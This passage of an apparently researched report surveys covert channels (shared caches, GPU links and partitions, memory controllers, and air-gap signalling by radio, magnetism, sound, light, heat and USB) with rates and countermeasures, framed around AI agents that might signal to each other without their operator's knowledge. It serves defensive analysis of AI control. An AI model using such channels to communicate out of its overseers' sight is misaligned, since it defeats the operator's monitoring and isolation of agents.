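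The other suggestion from Wu's team suits AI operators better. Processors already count events such as failed cache reads and locks on the memory bus, so the hypervisor can watch for unusual increases with little overhead. If it finds one, the provider moves the suspicious virtual machine to a server of its own. A false alarm then takes up some capacity but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The team didn't test this, and an AI workload that legitimately puts a heavy load on memory might well trigger a false alarm.

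### Graphics chips and the links between them

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many similar calculations at once, which suits both graphics and AI models. Many PC processors include a small GPU on the same chip. *Leaky Buddies* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2021) describes channels built between the GPU and the main processor cores of one such chip, an Intel Core i7-7700K. A channel through the cache that both use carried 120,000 bits per second with 2% errors. Another, through the internal connection leading to that cache, reached 400,000 bits per second with 0.8% errors.

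The machine was generally quiet, and its GPU could run only one such program at a time, so there was no interference on the GPU side. Dutta and colleagues propose giving the processor and the GPU separate parts of the cache and separating their memory requests, so that they no longer compete. They doubt that making the clock less precise, as Hu did on the VAX, would be easy here, because a program on the GPU can keep time for itself.

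Some systems have no shared cache to divide. On Nvidia's Orin boards, small computers of the type used in robots and vehicles, the processor and the GPU share only main memory. *MC3* (Dagli, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports sending up to 6,400 bits per second on these boards through interference between memory requests. The paper gives the error rate at that speed as under 1% in one place and 5% in another, and as 0.01% at 1,300 bits per second. Dagli and colleagues say that memory controllers that schedule requests with security in mind reduce this interference but cannot eliminate it.

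Large AI models run on servers with several GPUs, usually powerful ones. Nvidia connects its GPUs with a fast link called NVLink. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a channel between two GPUs that compete for this link, which carried over 70,000 bits per second with 4.78% errors. The study also found that one virtual machine on Google's cloud could detect another's activity on the link, but that experiment tested spying on a 3D graphics program, not cooperation between two programs. As defences, the study proposes restricting access to the counters that report traffic on the link and giving programs a coarser clock.

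Leaving out the NVLink connection between GPUs does not separate them completely. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran two programs on separate Nvidia GPUs in one server, with no NVLink between them. Each GPU has its own memory, but both also use the server's main memory through the same memory controller. A read from main memory took 845 nanoseconds when the other GPU was idle and 336 nanoseconds longer when it was busy.

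Song's team used this delay to send 20 bits per second. A random string of 512 bits arrived without errors, and three later transmissions had errors in 1–2% of their bits. One test at 50 bits per second did about as well, but at 100 the error rate rose to 9%. No unrelated GPU jobs were running. The delay was also detectable from inside a container, a common way to isolate a program, and from a separate user account on the same server.

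Song and colleagues tested two remedies. The better one is to have the two programs use different memory controllers, since large servers often have more than one. This cut the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The other is to have a program use a constant amount of memory, so that its neighbour can't detect any changes. A spy could then do no better than guess, but the program had to keep 256 megabytes in constant use. This remedy works only if the sending program cooperates, so a company can use it to protect its own secrets from a spy but not to stop an agent that is trying to signal.

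### Partitioned chips

A large GPU often has more capacity than a single job needs, so owners divide it. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, or MIG, splits one chip into as many as seven parts. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) compares MIG with an older method that divides only the computing units and leaves the caches and memory control shared. MIG also divides the memory and gives each part its own path to it, which should remove most of the competition described so far.

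The scheduler study notes that MIG still leaves one component shared, a table of recently used memory addresses that saves the chip from looking them up again. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, reports that this table is enough to create a covert channel.

Nvidia's newer GH200 design has more shared parts. It puts an ordinary processor and a GPU on one module and lets the GPU work directly with the processor's memory. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of that memory, and driver software moves the busiest regions closer to the GPU. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that all MIG partitions of a GH200 share one set of counters and one driver. Two programs, each in its own partition and container and without special privileges, used the counters to send about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or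 15,500 with about 5%. A separate channel, based on delays in the driver, carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose extending MIG so that each partition gets its own counters and its own share of the driver's time. Dividing the counters requires new hardware. Nvidia already gives each customer a separate driver on some other systems, but it did not offer this on the GH200. The team suspects that separate drivers might only move the leak to the software that manages them.

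Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the team that it did not consider them a security issue. It said that the leak reveals only coarse information about a neighbour and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The team replied that its method doesn't require them to. The coarseness of the leak does limit a spy somewhat, since a spy can take only what the neighbour happens to reveal, though the team could still identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy. It matters much less when two programs cooperate, because they can communicate at 8,500 bits per second, which is 85 times the rate that the Orange Book called high.

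Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite four other studies that found leaks between MIG partitions, which suggests that the problem is more than an oversight in a single product. Partitioning also wastes capacity because the parts come in fixed sizes. In an example from *Flex-MIG* (2025), a job that needs three computing slices and 15 gigabytes of memory has to take four slices and 20 gigabytes, and one that needs five slices and 25 gigabytes has to take seven slices and 40 gigabytes.

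### What confidential computing protects

In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so that other customers, and even the server's owner, cannot read it. Customers can also check that the server is running the software they expect. This helps a company that wants to keep its model weights secret on someone else's machines.

The technology offers much less protection against covert channels. Encrypted data still take up space in a cache and wait at a memory controller, so a neighbouring program can detect the delay without being able to read the data. The technology is also designed for programs that are not trying to leak their own secrets. If an AI agent is trying to signal, the encryption protects it. The encryption may even hinder oversight when the company monitoring the agent also runs the server, because the company can no longer inspect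 the agent's memory from outside.

The 2024 survey concludes that "logical partitioning alone does not guarantee security" and calls for careful validation. It describes the connections between GPUs as an under-protected target, particularly in AI data centres. Nvidia's answer to Nazaraliyev's team shows how a vendor can exclude such leaks from its promises. An operator who relies on a vendor's isolation therefore has to ask which leaks the vendor counts as failures, and whether the vendor considered cooperating programs or only spying ones.

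### Quiet laboratories and busy machines

The published rates differ by a factor of two million. The table shows how long one megabyte would take to send at each rate if errors and repeats added no time.

| Experiment | What the programs shared | Bits per second | One megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | cache, Amazon's cloud | 0.2 | 15 months |
| Wu and colleagues | path to memory, Amazon's cloud | 108 | 21 hours |
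| Maurice and colleagues | cache, Amazon's cloud | 362,000 | 22 seconds |
| Dutta and colleagues | connection to the cache in one Intel chip | 400,000 | 20 seconds |
| Dagli and colleagues | main memory of a small board | 6,400 | 21 minutes |
| *NVBleed* | link between two GPUs | 70,000 | 2 minutes |
| Song and colleagues | memory controller of a server | 20 | 4.6 days |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | counters in a partitioned GPU | 8,500 | 16 minutes |

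The fastest of these channels would take nearly four months to send 500 gigabytes of model weights, but most of them could send a short password in under a second.

Many of the rates come from mostly idle machines, and other programs can reduce them a great deal. In an earlier experiment that Maurice and colleagues cite, adding a third virtual machine cut a cache channel from 215 to 81 bits per second and raised its error rate from 5% to 28%. But their own channel lost only about a quarter of its speed under a much heavier load, because they had designed it to tolerate noise. Wu's channel on EC2 dropped below 50 bits per second when the scheduler interfered and recovered by itself afterwards. An operator would be unwise to rely on other programs to slow these channels, since most servers have quiet hours.

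Song's team found no leak from one production system, which ran a seven-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The team tried to detect from another GPU when the model was active, but in four set-ups, including one with 48 requests at a time, the detector did no better than chance. The model's traffic to main memory came in short bursts, and in a separate test the team saw no leak when average traffic was below about 2 gigabytes per second. These results are reassuring about spying on a busy model, but they are little evidence about two programs that cooperate, because the sender in a covert channel decides how much traffic to produce.

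The larger uncertainty is whether AI agents could set up such a channel between themselves, or would try to. Nobody tested this. In all of these experiments, people wrote both programs, tuned them for one type of hardware and knew that the other program was there. Agents might need less human help than one would hope, since Nazaraliyev and colleagues used language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to write and debug their code faster. Still, all of these channels require the ability to run arbitrary code and measure time precisely. An agent that can only write text and call a few approved tools has far fewer ways to create a channel than one that can run any program it writes, so restricting which agents may run code is probably the easiest precaution.

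### Separate hardware and its price

Ristenpart and colleagues considered hiding where virtual machines are placed, but this would only slow a determined attacker. They also considered disguising the delays, but this works only if somebody has thought of every channel, a difficulty Lampson also faced in 1973. They concluded that the "only foolproof solution" was to let customers insist on servers that hold only their own virtual machines. An operating system such as seL4 can divide caches and processor time between programs, but it cannot divide hardware that provides no way to divide it. NIST's draft guidance for data centres also warns about shared AI hardware.

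For a large customer of an ordinary cloud, the cost should be small. The customer pays for the unused part of its last server, so the team calculated that it need waste no more than one physical machine for each type of virtual machine. Amazon's actual prices were higher. In January 2012, a dedicated instance cost 23.5% more per hour than an ordinary one, and each customer paid an extra $10 an hour for each region, regardless of the number of instances. Wu and colleagues calculated that a customer with 20 small instances would pay more than six times the normal bill. For a customer with thousands of instances, the fixed fee would have added little, and the total premium would have been close to 23.5%.

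Paying those prices protected a customer from other customers' programs but did not separate its own programs from one another. An operator needs that second kind of separation if it is concerned that its agents might communicate without its knowledge. In 2009, Ristenpart's team estimated that one of Amazon's servers could hold eight small virtual machines, so a customer who wanted each of them alone on a server would have needed up to eight times as many servers.

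On AI chips, the operator also has to decide how much hardware each agent needs to itself. Its own MIG partition is not enough on a GH200, and its own GPU is not enough if that GPU shares NVLink or a memory controller with another. Separate memory controllers in one server nearly eliminated the channel that Song's team had found, but they leave any other connection inside the server in place, and the team did not measure how much the arrangement reduces speed. Giving each agent its own server removes all of these channels but is by far the most expensive choice. Companies save money by letting one copy of a model answer many agents at once, and agents that must not share a server each need their own copy.

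## Separate machines in one room: the air-gap experiments

Agents may run on separate servers that stand in the same room but have no network connection between them. Since the late 1990s, researchers have published many experiments in which data crossed such an air gap by radio, magnetism, sound, light, heat or electric current. A large share come from one group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Mordechai Guri, a member of that group, surveys the field in *Mind The Gap* (2024) and sorts the channels by medium.

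In most of these experiments, an attacker has already put malicious software on an isolated computer and wants to send a stolen password or encryption key to a phone, a hidden sensor or a second infected computer. Getting software onto the machine is easier for AI agents, because an agent that can run code is already a program there. Receiving the signal is probably harder, because the receiver would have to be another server, and servers have few sensors.

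### Radio

The clock that times a computer's memory gives off radio waves, and a program changes these waves slightly when it uses the memory. Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (*BitJabber*, 2020) used this effect to send up to 300,000 bits per second from an office desktop computer, with errors in just under 1% of the bits. The fastest earlier air-gap channel they knew of had reached 4,000 bits per second. Their program needed no administrator rights, but they received the signal with an antenna connected to a software-defined radio, a cheap radio that leaves most of the signal processing to a computer.

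For that record, the antenna was right beside the sender. In a more realistic test, the computer and the antenna were in neighbouring offices with 15 cm of concrete between them, and the channel still carried 100,000 bits per second, with about 0.5% of them wrong. The team could pick up a usable signal from about 3 metres away if the computer had a metal case, and from more than 8 metres if a sheet of tempered glass replaced the metal side panel.

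Zhan and colleagues also rebuilt GSMem, an older channel from the Ben-Gurion group that relies on the same emissions. Its inventors had reported errors in 0.087% of bits at 1,000 bits per second. Zhan's team measured 4.7% with the antenna close by and 38% through the concrete wall, where guessing would give 50%. On a second computer, the rate through the wall was 5.5%. They attributed the difference from the original result to their cheaper radio and ordinary office background noise. Yu, Fu and colleagues, who also work on radio from computer memory, call such demonstrations "less convincing" because they use ideal surroundings and fixed positions.

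Concrete weakens these signals only slightly, but a Faraday cage, an enclosure of metal sheet or mesh, blocks most radio waves. Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers in one.

### Magnetic fields and metal shielding

A processor draws more current when it works harder, and the current creates a magnetic field around the wires that feed it. In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used programs to vary this field and placed a magnetic sensor nearby to measure it. They tested six types of computer, including a twelve-core IBM server, so this is one of the few air-gap experiments with the kind of machine found in a data centre.

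The paper's summary gives a rate of 1 to 40 bits per second, and later papers tend to quote the 40. When the server was transmitting at 40 bits per second, there were no errors only if the sensor was right against the case, and 30% of the bits were wrong at 20 cm. At 10 bits per second, there were no errors at 20 cm, but 28% of the bits were wrong at 40 cm. At 1 bit per second, there were no errors up to a metre away, but a fifth of the bits were wrong at 120 cm.

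Slow magnetic fields get through shielding that stops radio because of the way metal shields work. A changing field drives electric currents in the metal, and these currents produce a field of their own that opposes the first. The faster the field changes, the stronger the currents, so a radio wave largely cancels itself out while a slow field passes with little loss. Engineers describe this with the skin depth, the thickness of metal in which a field falls to about 37% of its original strength:

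δ = √(ρ / (πfμ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency of the field, and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, or how strongly it responds to magnetism. At 800 megahertz, the memory clock frequency in one of Zhan's computers, the skin depth of copper is about 0.0023 mm, so a sheet 1 mm thick is more than 400 skin depths and nothing measurable gets through. At 50 hertz the skin depth is about 9 mm, so the same sheet is only about a tenth of a skin depth thick.

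The shape and size of the enclosure also matter. Guri and colleagues calculated that closed metal boxes with walls of 0.5 to 3 mm weaken fields below 50 hertz by 5 dB at most, which leaves at least about a third of the signal's power. They also detected a steady signal one metre from a desktop computer in a Faraday cage, nearly twice as strong as the average background. This is good evidence that the field escapes, but a steady signal carries no data, and the paper gives no error rates for the caged computer.

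*Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes a later experiment with graphics cards. The researchers put a computer in a Faraday cage and a magnetic sensor that cost about $3 in a nearby drawer. They sent text and private encryption keys to the sensor at 72 bits per second, with errors in 0.9% of the bits. Error correction reduced the rate to 41 bits per second and the errors to less than 0.1%. At that rate, one of their 256-byte keys takes 50 seconds to send.

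The highest rate with few errors was about 133 bits per second, at a distance of 10 cm. Depending on the card, 1.2% to 3.0% of the bits were wrong. In a separate test of distance, errors reached 5.5% at 35 cm. The same program also affected radio waves from the card's memory. A directional antenna picked up these waves 14 metres away, but a Faraday cage would block them.

Xiao and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft have reported using air-gapped set-ups for critical AI infrastructure. The team's tests used three consumer graphics cards in a Windows PC. Data-centre GPUs draw more power and may produce stronger fields, but they stand in rooms full of similar equipment, and the team did not test how well the channel works amid that much interference.

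Distance protects against magnetic fields better than thin metal does. In theory, the field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the field, a loss of about 18 dB. Guri and colleagues found that their server's field fell by a factor of 13 between 20 cm and a metre, rather than the theoretical 125, probably because the server is too large to behave like a point at such short range. They still detected nothing useful beyond 150 cm, though a more sensitive sensor would reach further.

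### Sound

A loudspeaker can play tones above about 18,000 hertz, which most adults can't hear, and an ordinary microphone can record them. *PowerHammer* (2018) mentions a 2013 experiment in which Michael Hanspach used such tones to link two laptops 19 metres apart at 20 bits per second. Each laptop needed both a speaker and a microphone, and computers at secure sites are less likely to have both.

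Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, replaced the second laptop with a smartwatch, reasoning that people wear watches into places where they may not bring a computer. The attacker has to infect both the computer and the watch. The study reports 5 to 50 bits per second at more than 6 metres. However, if the watch is on the far arm and the wearer's torso blocks the sound, the signal can lose more than 30 dB, or 99.9% of its power.

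The results look more solid at the slow end of this range than at the fast end. A laptop's built-in speaker sent 5 bits per second without errors at every distance tested, up to 9 metres. At 50 bits per second, the error rate was 8.3% at 1 metre, zero from 2 to 4 metres, 12.5% at 6 metres, zero at 7, 100% at 8 and zero at 9. Guri suggests that reflections may explain the recovery. Nearly all the error rates in the tables are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each test message was only about 24 bits long. If so, one wrong bit would change the error rate by about four percentage points, so these percentages are weak evidence of how reliable the channel would be over a longer message.

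A computer without a loudspeaker can still send data by sound. Experimenters have done this by varying the speed of cooling fans and by moving a hard disk's arm, and Zhan and colleagues list the best rates as 0.25 bits per second for fans and 3 for hard disks. According to Guri's survey, power supplies and graphics card fans also work, and one experiment used a loudspeaker instead of a microphone as the receiver. People in the room might notice a fan that keeps changing speed. They probably wouldn't in a data centre, but the noise of the other fans would also make the signal harder to receive.

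### Light

Indicator lights can send data by blinking much faster than the eye can follow. The fastest air-gap channel before *BitJabber* used a hard drive's activity light to send 4,000 bits per second. Keyboard lights reached 450 bits per second, and a monitor's power light reached 20. The receiver needs a clear view of the light, but Guri's survey mentions cameras, some on drones, that read the lights of routers, network cards and drives from tens or hundreds of metres away.

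Many security cameras can send signals as well as receive them, because they have infrared lamps for seeing in the dark. *BeatCoin* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which infected cameras used these lamps to communicate over hundreds of metres.

An opaque wall stops all of these channels. Zhan and colleagues doubt that attackers will often control a camera pointed at a well-protected computer, and a data hall without windows is a harder target than an office. But many data centres have security cameras, so the operator should treat the camera network as part of the system it wants to isolate.

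### Heat

Two ordinary computers can exchange data through heat without extra equipment. In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) placed two desktop PCs next to each other and ran heavy calculations on one. Its fans blew out warm air, and a temperature sensor built into the other PC registered the change. Either machine can send, so commands could travel one way and replies the other.

The thermal channel carries between 1 and 8 bits per hour. With the cases touching, the neighbouring machine warmed by one degree in three minutes and by four degrees in 26 minutes. Each additional centimetre between the cases added about 20 seconds to the time it took to warm by the first degree. At 30 to 35 cm, the neighbouring machine never warmed by more than one degree, the smallest change its sensor could register. Beyond 40 cm, the sensor registered no change.

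Position mattered as much as distance. When one PC lay on top of the other, the upper one took five minutes to warm the lower one by a degree, while the lower one took twelve minutes to do the same to the upper one. When the PCs were on a table in the middle of a room, away from walls that would trap the warm air, the first degree took about 25 minutes. A program inside a virtual machine could heat its host nearly as well as one outside, warming the neighbouring PC by three degrees instead of four.

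At 8 bits per hour, the channel can carry 192 bits, or 24 characters of text, in a day. The Orange Book recommended auditing channels faster than 0.1 bits per second, which is about 45 times this rate. *BeatCoin*, from the same research group, calls this channel less relevant for stealing a 256-bit key because it is so slow. Sending the key would take at least 32 hours.

### Power lines and USB ports

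Changes in the current a computer draws are detectable in the building's wiring, as well as in the magnetic field around the computer's own wiring. Zhan and colleagues explain that the receiver in *PowerHammer* can sit either on the lines that lead to the computer's outlet or at the building's main electrical panel. The reported rates are 1,000 and 10 bits per second, with the slower one presumably at the panel, where the currents of many devices mix. Both placements require someone to fit a sensor to the wiring.

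*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) describes a channel that uses a computer's control over its USB devices. A program on the isolated computer changes the state of an attached device, and the receiver detects the change, such as a phone starting or stopping charging or a mouse's light going out. Unlike most of the other channels, this one requires administrator rights.

In this paper, the team is unusually open about its failures. It tried two phones and five other devices on each of two computers, and 7 of the 14 combinations gave no usable channel. Both phones worked on both computers, at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. None of the other devices worked on the desktop, which ran Ubuntu. On the Windows laptop, a mouse reached 1 bit per second, and a webcam and a USB hub each reached 0.25, but a keyboard and a wireless headset adapter did not work. The headset kept playing music after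 the program had supposedly switched it off.

Choi and colleagues also received the signal by radio, but they tested this only with the antenna touching the USB cable. They did not measure error rates systematically. With the iPhone, a person watched the charging symbol and wrote down the bits. Phones sometimes lit up during the transmission, so anyone nearby might notice that something was wrong.

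The table lists one study or channel for each of these methods, from fastest to slowest. All the methods also need a program on the sending computer.

| Study | Medium | Distance | Bits per second | What else the attacker had to control | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | radio from memory | antenna beside the PC; a third of the rate through a wall | 300,000 | radio receiver nearby | metal enclosure |
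| Hard-drive light, as listed by Zhan and colleagues | light | line of sight | 4,000 | camera or light sensor | opaque walls, covered lights |
| *PowerHammer* | current in power lines | anywhere on the right wiring | 10 or 1,000 | sensor fitted to the wiring | control of access to the wiring |
| Xiao and colleagues | magnetic field of a GPU | 10 cm | 133 | magnetic sensor | distance, magnetic shielding |
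| Guri, *SmartAttack* | ultrasound | more than 6 m | 5 to 50 | a smartwatch | no loudspeakers, no watches |
| Guri and colleagues | magnetic field of a processor | 1 m at the lowest rate, almost none at the highest | 1 to 40 | magnetic sensor | distance, magnetic shielding |
| Choi and colleagues | state of USB devices | attached phone, or a view of the device | 0.2 to 1 | administrator rights; a phone or an observer | limits on phones and USB devices |
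| Guri, *BitWhisper* | heat | up to 40 cm | 0.0003 to 0.002 | the second PC | more space between machines |

### Why the rates differ so much

The fastest channel in the table is more than a hundred million times as fast as the slowest. Most of the difference comes from how quickly each physical effect can change, which is the bandwidth B in Shannon's formula. If a temperature takes three minutes to rise by a degree and at least as long to fall again, it can go up and down about ten times an hour, or less than 0.003 hertz. Guri and colleagues used magnetic fields in a band of 50 hertz. The radio signals in *BitJabber* spread over about 25 megahertz, half a million times the width of the magnetic band.

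The signal-to-noise ratio has a smaller effect on the rate, since it appears in Shannon's formula only inside a logarithm. It has a large effect on the distance, though, because a channel stops being useful when the signal is too weak relative to the noise. Guri and colleagues used the formula and their measurements to calculate a capacity of roughly 30 to 300 bits per second for desktop computers and the server, depending on distance. Their actual transmissions were much slower, with 1 bit per second at a metre, so better receivers and codes could raise some of these rates considerably.

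Published rates for the same channel can also differ, so it isn't always clear which to quote. Zhan and colleagues list GSMem at 1,000 bits per second, while Xiao and colleagues list it at 2. The higher figure probably comes from a dedicated radio receiver and the lower one from a basic mobile phone. For the magnetic channel in *ODINI*, Zhan and colleagues list 40 bits per second and Xiao and colleagues list 10. Each team used its table to show how far its own channel improves on earlier ones, so neither table is a neutral ranking.

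### What a rack server has and lacks

A rack server has many components that can send signals, including processors, memory, fans, power supplies and indicator lights, and an AI server also has several GPUs. It usually has no loudspeaker, monitor or mouse, and no phone should be charging from it. The programs in *BitJabber*, *ODINI* and Xiao's study ran with ordinary user rights, and Guri's group found that running in a virtual machine hardly weakened the heat or the magnetic signal. An agent that can run any code would therefore be able to send over several of these channels, if it knew how to use them.

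Few servers would make good receivers, because they don't normally contain microphones, cameras, magnetic sensors or radio antennas. The temperature sensor is the only receiver in the table that a standard server already has, and heat is by far the slowest medium. The faster channels let an agent signal to a device that someone has brought into the room. This creates a serious risk that secrets could be stolen, but it doesn't connect agents on two servers. To link them, someone would have to add a suitable sensor to the second server or plant hardware with its own hidden transmitter and receiver.

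Guri did not test the heat channel in a rack, so how well it would work there is uncertain. Servers in a rack sit directly above one another, as in the arrangement where the lower PC warmed up in five minutes. But powerful fans push air through them from front to back, and Guri found that a free flow of cool air made the channel much slower. Writing documents and watching videos did not disturb the receiving PC's temperature reading, but if an AI server and its neighbours run at full power for most of the day, there is little room for a deliberate rise in temperature. Guri also used a virtual machine only to send, so his results do not show that a program inside one could read the host's temperature sensors.

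Noise from other equipment could also interfere with the magnetic and radio channels. In *ODINI*, running a backup or a heavy calculation on the sending computer lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from about 36 dB to between 32 and 34 dB, a minor loss at 20 cm. None of these teams tested a hall with hundreds of servers, where conditions are very different from those in a laboratory with one computer.

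### Real attacks have used USB drives

Attackers have broken into air-gapped networks, but the documented attacks relied on USB drives rather than the methods tested in these experiments. In 2021 Alexis Dorais-Joncas and Facundo Munoz of the security company ESET reviewed the malicious software known to target such networks. Guri reports that they counted more than 17 sets of tools, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Another of the tools, Agent.btz, infected a classified US military network in 2008, and the Department of Defense responded by banning removable flash drives from government computers.

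Newer cases in Guri's survey also involve USB drives. USBCulprit, which researchers discovered in 2020, searches an infected computer for documents and hides encrypted copies on a USB drive that somebody may later plug into another network. In June 2023 the security company Check Point reported WispRider, which also spreads by USB and can reach isolated systems. The survey also covers insiders such as Edward Snowden, who reportedly copied classified files to portable storage. It gives no confirmed case of malware sending data out of a real target by sound, heat, light or radio. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu claimed to have found malware that used ultrasound to communicate between computers, but other researchers never confirmed it.

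Attackers prefer USB drives because they usually need one to get the malware in, and it can carry far more data out. Even at the top speed of *BitJabber*, with the antenna right beside the computer, a gigabyte takes more than seven hours and 500 gigabytes of model weights take five months. No attacks through physical covert channels are known, but some may have gone undetected, because these channels leave nothing in a network log and investigators rarely measure magnetic fields. Still, an operator with isolated AI servers should worry about storage devices first. If staff carry drives between machines, an agent can leave a long message in a file for another agent to read without special hardware.

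### Countermeasures and their costs

Removing parts that a machine does not need is the cheapest measure. Guri recommends removing or disabling loudspeakers and microphones, which security specialists call an audio gap. Office computers can then no longer play sound or join calls, but rack servers don't need to do either. Servers can also do without unused USB ports and most indicator lights, although technicians use some of the lights to find a failed drive. Fans, processors and memory have to stay because the machine needs them to run.

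An operator can also withhold the readings that a receiver needs. Kemmerer's condition that the receiver must be able to detect a change applies to a room as well as to a chip. An agent that cannot read any temperature sensor or fan speed cannot receive messages through the heat channel between servers. Most agents have no legitimate use for these readings, so blocking them should do little harm. The operator's maintenance software still needs them, so agents must not be able to read its logs.

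Separation works well against heat and magnetic fields, which fade over short distances, but it takes up space. A full-height rack with room for 42 of the thinnest servers would hold only five with 40 cm between them. The usual defence against a hidden sensor is to ban phones, watches and other electronics from zones around sensitive machines, as official emanation standards also do. Guri warns that such bans are hard to enforce, because people try to get around them and somebody has to keep checking. They can also slow ordinary work.

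Ordinary metal shielding is effective against radio. Zhan and colleagues found that even standard computer cases differ a lot in how much radio they let through, so manufacturers could reduce leakage somewhat with better designs. Shielding against low-frequency magnetic fields requires a special alloy such as mu-metal, which guides the field around the protected space. Guri and colleagues consider this impractical outside military and scientific settings. A magnetically shielded room has several layers of such metal, weighs several tons and is expensive, and the lowest frequencies are still hard to block.

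Noise can hide a signal that shielding lets through. Commercial generators produce magnetic fields hundreds of times stronger than a processor's, and active cancellation systems measure the field in a room and create an opposing one. Both are expensive. An ultrasonic jammer may disturb medical or industrial sensors that use the same frequencies. Ordinary random noise is not very effective against *BitJabber*, because the receiver's processing spreads out and weakens the noise. Zhan's team instead suggests noise that imitates the pattern of the memory clock.

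A cheaper option is to run a program that uses the processor or memory at random times, so that the sender loses control of the signal. The program slows the machine down for everyone, and malware with administrator rights can switch it off. An agent on a server is less likely to be able to switch it off if the agent lacks those rights and the operator runs the program outside the agent's virtual machine. But the program would still slow the server down, and on expensive AI hardware even a few percent would be costly.

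Security software on the computer can look for programs that vary their workload in strange ways, but many legitimate programs do the same, and tracing every program closely can slow the system severely. AI workloads would be especially hard to monitor this way because they naturally alternate between heavy calculation and waiting. Sensors in the room can detect unusual radio, magnetic or ultrasonic signals, but they are expensive, and Guri reports that they raise many false alarms because other computers, screens and machines constantly produce similar signals.

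The USB channel is the exception, because the computer can record each change in a device's state. Choi and colleagues suggest logging these changes and looking for devices that switch on and off repeatedly. They have not tested how many false alarms this would cause. The channel also requires administrator rights, and a program with those rights might be able to tamper with the log.

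## Emanation standards: what TEMPEST rules protect

Governments began trying to stop machines from leaking secrets by radio and through wiring about half a century before the first air-gap experiments. Their rules are known as TEMPEST, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) code name for the problem. They cover distance, shielding and wiring, and draft security standards for AI data centres borrow from them. But the rules were meant to stop a spy outside the building from picking up what a machine gave off by accident, not to stop two machines inside the building from signalling to each other on purpose.

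### Discovery, secrecy and a van in London

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer. According to *TEMPEST*, a 1972 NSA history declassified in 2007, a Bell Labs researcher was testing one of these mixers when a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine advanced. The researcher could read the message being encrypted from these spikes.

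The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit these emanations outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York, about 80 feet across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the plain text.

Bell Labs then built a mixer with shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps turned it down. The shielding almost sealed the machine, which trapped heat, hindered repairs and made the controls hard to reach. Commanders received a warning instead, with advice to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres.

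After the war people forgot the problem until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it by reading plain text a quarter of a mile down a signal line. New rules required cipher centres to control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their signals would mix, or get a waiver. The NSA history calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain.

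Soldiers inspected these zones for hidden receivers. In 1962 an officer in Japan found an antenna under the eaves of a hospital building, perhaps 100 feet from his cipher centre. It disappeared before investigators could examine it.

By the 1970s the subject had vanished from the open literature, according to *Emission Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's 2008 textbook on security engineering. It returned in 1985 with *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, by Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch post and telephone company. He showed that an ordinary television set with about $15 of extra parts could clearly display what was on a computer screen about 50 metres away, or 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. He estimated that a better antenna and favourable conditions could extend the range to about a kilometre. In February 1985 he and the BBC demonstrated the method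 in London from a van with a ten-metre mast, and none of the many people who watched asked what they were doing.

### Test levels and zones

The US standard for testing equipment is NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, dated 15 December 1992. A manufacturer that shows its product complies can get it onto NSA's *Certified TEMPEST Products List*, which agencies use to choose equipment for classified work. The standard has three levels, and Level I is the strictest. It covers electromagnetic emissions, not sound or heat. The part of the text reproduced by Cryptome, a website that publishes government documents, requires testers to record any emission that correlates with the data, even one below the limit.

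NATO's counterpart is SDIP-27. The current version seems to be the one NATO dates to May 2016. Its three levels correspond to the American ones. According to Test & Measurement Tips, Level A assumes an attacker one metre away or in the next room, Level B an attacker at 20 metres and Level C one at 100 metres, all without obstacles in between.

Anderson wrote that shielded equipment cost five times as much as ordinary PCs and was usually a generation behind them. After the Cold War, agencies with smaller budgets wanted to buy ordinary computers, so they began to match the equipment to the building. A computer with strong emanations can be acceptable in the middle of a large guarded site but not beside a public street.

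Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) outlines its approach in *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security*. The aim is always to limit the signal an attacker could receive at the perimeter, so the distance that matters is from the machine to the edge of the area the agency controls. BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* lists which class of device each zone requires.

| Zone | Distance to the boundary | Loss over that distance, compared with 1 m | Device for secret information | Device for confidential information |
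|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 20 m | 18 to 26 dB | Level A | Zone 1 |
| 1 | 20 to 100 m | 26 to 40 dB | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 m | 40 to 60 dB | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| 3 | over 1,000 m | over 60 dB | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

The losses in the third column follow from simple physics. A radio wave in open space spreads out, so its power falls with the square of the distance. Compared with one metre, the loss at d metres is

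L = 20 log₁₀ d decibels.

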